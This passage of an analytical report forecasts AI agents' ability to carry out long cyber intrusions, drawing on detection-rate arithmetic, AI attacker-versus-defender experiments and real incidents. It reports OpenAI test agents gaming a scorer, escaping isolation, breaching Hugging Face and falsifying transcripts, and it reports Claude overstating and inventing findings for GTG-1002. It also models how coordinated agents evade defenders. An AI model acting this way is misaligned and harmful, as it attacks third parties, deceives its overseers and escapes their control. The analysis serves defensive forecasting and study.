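If the multi-stage score is the chance of completing the work and the evasion score is the chance of going unnoticed, multiplying them gives a rough success rate of 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31% for GPT-6 Astra. Better hacking skill can therefore double the success rate even when evasion doesn't improve. But if evasion stayed at 52%, no model could succeed more than 52% of the time, and reaching 50% would require completing the work in 96% of attempts.

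Under those assumptions, the 40-hour forecast moves from October 2027 to May 2030, because going from 50% to 96% success on the logistic curve takes 5.4 more doublings, or 31 months at Lyptus's rate. If an intruder had to get past two such defences independently, its success rate could not exceed 27%, so there would be no date at which it reached 50%. On a network that nobody monitors, the evasion score hardly matters and the forecast stays at October 2027.

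Defenders can also take away the benefit of retrying. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate on the ten multi-stage scenarios but solved nine of them at least once, so an attacker who can retry gets closer to solving nine in ten.

### Twenty experiments with AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 20 experiments in which one AI agent attacked a network while another defended it. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five APTs (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean). The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics.

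The defender had a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten settings. It could read the network's logs and security alerts, block connections, and lock accounts. The attacker then had about five and a half hours. It began with an entry point and a list of goals, and could create extra agents to work in parallel.

One network simulated a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, a military training scenario, simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines in total and much stricter internal barriers. Each of the five imitated groups attacked each network once against each defender.

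| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker took, by run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 4.6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 9.8 |
| Military scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Military scenario | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.4 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten company runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates. They define a compromise as control of the whole domain (the system that manages a company's accounts and computers) or of at least three machines. The company run where the attacker took only two machines meets neither condition, so a count of nine would be more accurate. In the military run where the attacker took two machines, it did so after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers call this run a marginal defence.

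They conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome and that the choice of defender did not. The evidence about layout comes from only two networks, which differed in more than their barriers. The company network also had preset passwords on its security tools and elsewhere. Every run on a given network had the same barriers and passwords, so the twenty runs can't separate their effects.

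The military results are even weaker evidence about the defenders, because the study had no undefended runs for comparison. In the team's earlier work on the same networks, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. Five and a half hours was therefore probably too short for the military network even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, since the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating themselves. But the undefended attacker did eventually take over the network, so an attacker that runs out of ideas in one session can evidently still succeed in a later one.

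On the company network, the choice of defender mattered more than the researchers' verdict suggests. Opus 4.6 lost fewer machines than alias2-mini against each of the five imitated groups, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the two defenders were equally good. Losing two machines instead of twelve would matter a great deal to a company. The attacker took over the whole domain in only two of the five runs against Opus 4.6.

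Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the claim that its small model matches a leading one. The company markets its defensive AI as a "military-grade asset" in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, citing tests on ranges from CYBER RANGES, which also supplied both networks for the study. One of the paper's co-authors works for CYBER RANGES. Balassone and colleagues declared no competing interests. They published the machine counts that undercut the claim and reported their model's failures in detail, so the data seem more trustworthy than the headline claim. An AI model drafted the account of each run from the logs, and a person checked it.

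The experiments were designed to study attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack. In the early stages, the attackers behaved the same way whichever of the five groups they were imitating. On the company network, 55–80% of the observed behaviour matched the imitated group's public profile, but the attackers showed at most about a third of the behaviours listed in each profile. These results give some support to Lohn's suggestion that attackers who share a model could be hard to tell apart. The researchers also argue that anyone could now pose as a state group, but they did not test whether human investigators would be fooled.

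### Noticed but not stopped

The defenders usually noticed the attacker. On the company network, they did so in seven of the ten runs, after between 8 minutes and about 2 hours. The attacker still took over between two and twelve machines in each of those runs, and the defenders noticed it fastest in the run where they had the heaviest losses.

Balassone and colleagues therefore call detection time a poor predictor of the outcome. Detection seems to have helped when the defender could make use of it. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 3.75 machines in the four runs where it noticed the attacker, and eight in the one where it didn't. Noticing made almost no difference for alias2-mini, which lost an average of 9.3 machines when it noticed and 10.5 when it didn't. There were too few runs to be sure, but this fits the researchers' finding that preparation mattered more than reaction. Defenders who changed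 the preset passwords on their security tools before the attack contained the intruder much better. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker took control of the defenders' management software, after which the attacker's actions looked like ordinary administration.

The defenders also caused problems for themselves. Opus 4.6 caused five incidents in one run by tightening settings too aggressively, and alias2-mini once locked itself out. In a real company, such mistakes would interrupt other people's work, and a security team worried about this may respond more slowly.

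The attackers made little effort to hide, even when imitating groups known for stealth, so a careful attacker may take much longer to detect than these did. Balassone and colleagues suggest testing prompts that emphasise stealth.

With that caveat, they can be roughly compared with the 2% hourly risk of detection assumed earlier. Three of the ten company runs went unnoticed for five and a half hours, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 20% per hour. The next table applies both rates to the running times on Zero Energy.

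| Run on Zero Energy | Running time | Unnoticed at 2% per hour | Unnoticed at 20% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 42% | 0.01% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's. If the defender has a 20% chance of noticing the attacker each hour, that speedup alone raises the chance of going unnoticed from almost nothing to 3%. But few companies have a defender that continuously watches 20 machines, so 20% is probably far too high for most networks. The attackers in the experiments also often kept going after the defender noticed them, so their chance of success could be higher than their chance of going unnoticed.

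### The NCSC's judgement

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh judged that Zero Energy is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could perhaps compromise some British companies' networks on their own. According to Help Net Security, he based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters.

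The two judgements are compatible because many organisations don't have a capable security team. The first is also weaker than it may sound, because Zero Energy had no security team and so could not have produced evidence either way about evading one. Haigh did not claim that a good team would stop these models.

Diario TI reports him saying that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. In the experiments with AI defenders, noticing the attacker also seldom saved the company network. AISI, in a passage that Mathur quotes, says a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any team that was monitoring and responding. Irregular's evasion score is relevant only to avoiding defenders. Whether an attacker can outpace them depends on how its running time compares with their response time. A median running time of 15.4 hours gives a team that works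 around the clock a good chance to act, but a company whose analysts go home at six might not look at the alarm until the attack was nearly over.

In a February 2025 talk, Ghanem described AISI's plans for ranges that included defensive tools, and Zero Energy's automatic protection partly fulfils them. The next version will have the corrected starting position and stronger isolation between parts of the network, but the announced changes don't include a team of defenders. No post title listed on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announced a range with active defenders, though AISI may well be building one.

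### A delay or a ceiling

Forecasters need to know whether defenders delay models from reaching a given success rate or cap the rate they can reach. Balassone and colleagues report that, in the team's earlier experiments, adding AI defenders cut attackers' success rates by 0 to 55% compared with the same networks undefended.

Suppose a model finishes an attack 60% of the time without defenders, as the newer Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, and that defenders cut this by the full 55%, to 27%. One interpretation is that the defenders in effect made the attack a longer task. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the drop corresponds to 2.3 doublings of task length. Models would make up the difference in about 11 months at AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, or 13 months at Lyptus's. The forecast dates would then be about a year later at most.

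The other interpretation is that defenders catch 55% of otherwise successful attackers, regardless of the attackers' skill. In that case, even a model that never made a technical mistake would succeed only 45% of the time, so models would never reach 50% success.

Both interpretations fit a single generation of attackers, but their predictions for stronger models are very different. If a model succeeds 98% of the time on an undefended network, the first predicts about 92% success with defenders and the second about 44%, or roughly eleven versus five successes in twelve runs. Zero Energy would suit this test well because GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds in every undefended run, so any drop would be easy to see.

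Irregular's flat evasion score is evidence for a ceiling, at least over the few months it covers. The case for a delay is that much of the defenders' advantage depends on having time to react, and GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor. The Alias Robotics experiments don't distinguish between a ceiling and a delay, because every run used the same attacking model.

Defenders will also get better models, and a trend in attackers' time horizons leaves this out. Replacing alias2-mini with Opus 4.6 as the defender halved the number of machines lost on the company network, with the attacker unchanged. A forecast for defended networks would therefore need a trend for each side, but researchers have so far measured only the attackers'. They could measure the defenders' trend by running the same attacking model against several generations of defending models, and against human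 teams whose response times they record.

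## What AI-run intrusions in the real world show

Researchers built every network in the tests so far. Real intrusions can show whether agents sustain an operation on a network people depend on, and how much human direction they still need. Investigators have documented two in detail. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, ran a spying campaign largely through Claude Code. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In autumn 2026, three governments or government bodies reported AI-assisted attacks and the FBI warned about an AI hacking tool called ARTEX, but much less is public about those attacks.

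| Case | Duration | Work done by AI | Human decisions | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | not reported, though work continued over several days | 80–90% of tactical work | targets, exploitation, use of stolen credentials, data to take | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | about two and a half days inside | all of it | none during the attack | Hugging Face, and OpenAI a week later |
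| ARTEX intrusions, from August 2026 | in some, under three hours to privileged access | several stages, share not reported | an operator gives instructions | security companies and the FBI |
| Canada, European Commission, UK, autumn 2026 | not reported | not reported | not reported | the governments themselves |

### GTG-1002

The operators chose each target, and a program they had built around Claude Code split the intrusion into tasks for several copies of the model. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

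In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People accounted for about 3–5% of the time in those stages. Anthropic estimates that they contributed 10–20% of the effort across the whole campaign, presumably because they were more involved in choosing targets and starting each intrusion. Neither figure seems to include building the program that ran the agents.

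Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the speed, number and pattern of requests. At its peak the campaign made several requests per second, which is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands. But much of this activity was repetitive, such as cataloguing hundreds of services or sorting stolen records. By METR's rule, this is a short task repeated many times, so six hours of it doesn't imply a long time horizon. The models available in mid-September 2025 were also older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which AISI measured an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

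Human approval probably made up for some of the model's weakness. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. When a person catches a false success at the end of one stage, the agent doesn't build the next stage on it, so it can complete the operation without catching all of its own mistakes.

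Anthropic doesn't report how long any of the intrusions lasted. Claude kept notes that let the operators resume work after interruptions, and the group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Claude did most of the work of breaking in and taking the first data, but nobody has published evidence that it did the months of covert data collection that usually follow in espionage.

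Anthropic noticed the campaign because the suspicious activity went on for so long. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and doesn't mention any victim noticing first. It names no victims and publishes no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own logs, which security researchers criticised at the time. So nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed the 80–90% figure. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so if the operators also worked by hand or with other tools, the AI's true share was lower.

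### The breach of Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was running them through ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups.

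Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out the expected answers without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way, though it did not check for this. Hundreds of agents worked together to try to trick the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

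The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The action counts are Hugging Face's, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Event | Attacker actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises alerts about agents' activity on its internal systems | – |
| 8 July | agents reach the internet and start the main message board they use to cooperate | – |
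| 9 July | more agents get out of the test environment | 3,779 |
| 10 July | an agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | 1,135 |
| 11 July | agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | 7,677 |
| 12 July | agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers, and many agents' runs end | 3,892 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access | 1,130 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | – |
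| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its agents | – |

The agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the hacking tests, according to a passage reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were inside the company's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to its timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

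This is the clearest known case of AI agents sustaining a real intrusion for days without human direction. But we can't tell from the two and a half days how long they could have continued. A large share of the agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the researchers don't know why. Hugging Face removed the rest a day later. We also don't know how many hours the same intrusion would have taken a professional red team, so we can't place it on the time-horizon scale.

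Some of the conditions would be hard for a criminal to reproduce. The research model was never meant for release, and Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The agents also had no particular reason to hide from Hugging Face. When they tried to cover their tracks, they were hiding from the test's scorer and only rarely from people, so the case provides little evidence about stealth.

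The AIs succeeded at the intrusion, but by 13 July they had not achieved their goal of finding a general way to trick the scorer. They sometimes disagreed with one another, and some crashed their own runs in experiments. A human group with a clear goal might have wasted less effort but might also have given up sooner.

### Alarms at both ends

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, made some changes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings.

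Hugging Face was quicker. An AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so we can't tell how much of the two and a half days passed before detection and how much was response time.

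At first, neither company knew they were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was behind the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after another internal alert on 19 July, when staff found stolen credentials that matched those Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server address during its investigation. OpenAI took nine days to recognise an attack by its own agents, so identifying a criminal who uses someone else's model could take much longer.

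The Hugging Face case is better documented than GTG-1002, because three organisations with different interests published overlapping accounts. The independent review still has gaps, because OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, and the reviewers did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of those transcripts. Accounts of the motive also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the attacking agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

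### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX is a program that connects AI agents to an outside model and automates several stages of an intrusion. Its author published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after criminals used it. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also noted that ARTEX generates noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to respond. This is consistent with speed partly replacing stealth.

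The three-hour figure, like the fastest-quarter figures in Palo Alto Networks' report, describes some intrusions but is weak evidence about the typical one, and it doesn't cover the rest of the operation. The FBI found that the attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they were cheap. Even DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro did poorly on AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, so attackers who needed an agent that could finish a long intrusion would probably have paid for a better one. These attackers seem to prefer many cheap attempts against weakly protected systems.

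The published results fit that description, but reports disagree on how many targets were breached. One campaign used a compromise at ConnectWise, a software supplier, to reach its customers. Some coverage implied that the attackers had got into more than 2,250 customer environments, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says that is how many they tried to sign in to. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 compromises, or about 7%. Citing CrowdStrike, the same article says a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda attacked over 200 organisations with ARTEX and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, also citing CrowdStrike, says the group breached about 140 in 11 days. The higher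 figure may count targets as breaches.

The ARTEX agents' claims of success are no more reliable than those of the agents GTG-1002 used. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems in October and November, but could not verify what they claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

The government attacks are even harder to interpret. Canada announced on 30 November that it had detected unauthorised activity over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI tools. Its foreign ministry had found a breach of the export permit system, but according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026), officials didn't identify the attackers or say whether they had taken any information. On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department, which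 forced some services offline.

On 22 October, the European Commission detected an attack that likely used AI, and by 19 November it had restored most of the affected applications, according to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*. Those four weeks are the recovery time, not the length of the intrusion. Canada did not link its case to the other two. None of the three has published enough to tell whether "AI-assisted" means that a person used a chatbot to write a script or that agents ran the entire attack.

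A rise in the number of intrusions is better supported. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to, insure against or otherwise deal with breaches, and many reported 30–100% more breach activity than a year earlier, according to BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. One would expect more attacks if AI lets small groups run several campaigns at once, though we can't tell from the survey how much of the rise AI caused. When a breached American company tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and asked the company to wait, which suggests that people are still the bottleneck in collecting ransoms.

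### Which stages attackers give to AI

Anthropic has also studied less spectacular misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 into MITRE ATT&CK categories.

| Purpose | Share of accounts that used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84% |
| Developing malicious software | 67% |
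| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Privilege escalation and final impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. That fits *RangeFactory*'s finding that models often gained a foothold and then failed to build on it. But the low figure for lateral movement may mean only that most of the accounts never got far enough into a network to need it. Much of the high figure for avoiding detection comes from making software harder to recognise before an attack, which is a different problem from staying unnoticed for days. ATT&CK also lists dozens of techniques under that heading, so an account has many ways to qualify.

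Attackers were shifting towards using AI for work inside networks. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to look up accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and its use to automate data theft rose by 6.2%, while its use to develop tools fell by 12%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though the researchers say better detection may explain some of this. The data end in March 2026, just before Claude Mythos Preview, so they probably understate what attackers do with newer models.

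Counting stages also doesn't measure how much of an operation an agent ran without help. GTG-1002 used about 30 techniques, as did dozens of accounts rated medium risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It differed from those accounts because its agents linked the stages together.

### Many agents on one operation

A time horizon describes one agent working alone, but neither GTG-1002 nor the Hugging Face attack relied on a single agent. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. One agent found the exposed credentials and an initial weakness, another reproduced the result and shared it, and a third ran the first commands on the company's servers, so no single agent had to carry out the whole attack.

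A simple model shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose an intrusion has *k* stages and an agent has a chance *p* of succeeding at each. If *N* agents work separately, at least one of them has to succeed at every stage. If they share their progress, each stage needs only one success, and everyone continues from there:

$$P_{\text{separate}} = 1-(1-p^k)^N \qquad P_{\text{shared}} = \big(1-(1-p)^N\big)^k$$

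With five stages and a 20% chance at each, the results are:

| Number of agents | Working separately | Sharing progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 57% |
| 50 | 1.6% | over 99.9% |

A group of agents can therefore complete an operation far longer than any one agent's time horizon, as long as they can divide it into stages, recognise real successes and pass them on. The work can also continue after individual agents stop. The agent that started the message board handed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and GTG-1002's framework achieved something similar by keeping written records between sessions. A forecast based on a single agent's horizon would give too late a date for attackers who can organise agents this way.

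The model is too optimistic in treating the agents' attempts as independent, because copies of one AI system tend to fail at the same things. If the system can't complete one of the five stages, fifty agents do no better than one. Agents that start with different tasks and information may vary more than agents repeating the same attempt, but nobody has measured how much more.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even running for a very long time. They warn that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents. Much of the effort was clearly duplicated or wasted. The 17,600 recovered actions average only about 25 per participating agent over four and a half days, though Hugging Face didn't recover everything.

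A large group also costs more. If all 700 agents had used as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, at the same price, they would have cost about $118,000. A handful of agents gives much of the benefit in the table, so most criminals would do better with that. Cost matters less to an attacker who doesn't pay. In the ARTEX activity that Amazon recorded, stolen credentials for AI services were used to search for more.

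### Which cases come to light

Every case in this section is one that somebody noticed, and those cases differ from the rest. Anthropic could find GTG-1002 only because the group used a model that Anthropic hosts. The FBI's finding about which models ARTEX users prefer comes from attackers' servers that investigators could examine. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and operators who leave one exposed are probably not the most careful. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the company had enough detail to classify them.

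Investigators also have to recognise that AI was involved. A burst of thousands of actions is easy to attribute to agents, but an agent that works slowly and copies an administrator's habits would look like a person. The known cases are therefore probably faster and noisier than AI-run intrusions in general, so they are poor evidence that agents can't be stealthy.

Longer operations are also more likely to be discovered. At a detection risk of about 0.2% per calendar hour, which corresponds to Mandiant's median, defenders would notice 5% of one-day intrusions and 76% of 30-day intrusions while they were under way. A quick theft with no ransom demand could easily go unrecorded, so there are probably more successful short attacks than reports suggest. Failed attempts also go unrecorded because few victims investigate them, which makes AI attackers look more successful than they are.

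The longest operations also take months to discover. If a spy had begun an intrusion with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra when it came out in September 2026, and the intrusion went unnoticed for the 122 days typical of espionage, the victim would find it in about January 2027. As of early December 2026, no one had reported a months-long espionage operation run by agents, but given this delay, that is very weak evidence that none was under way.
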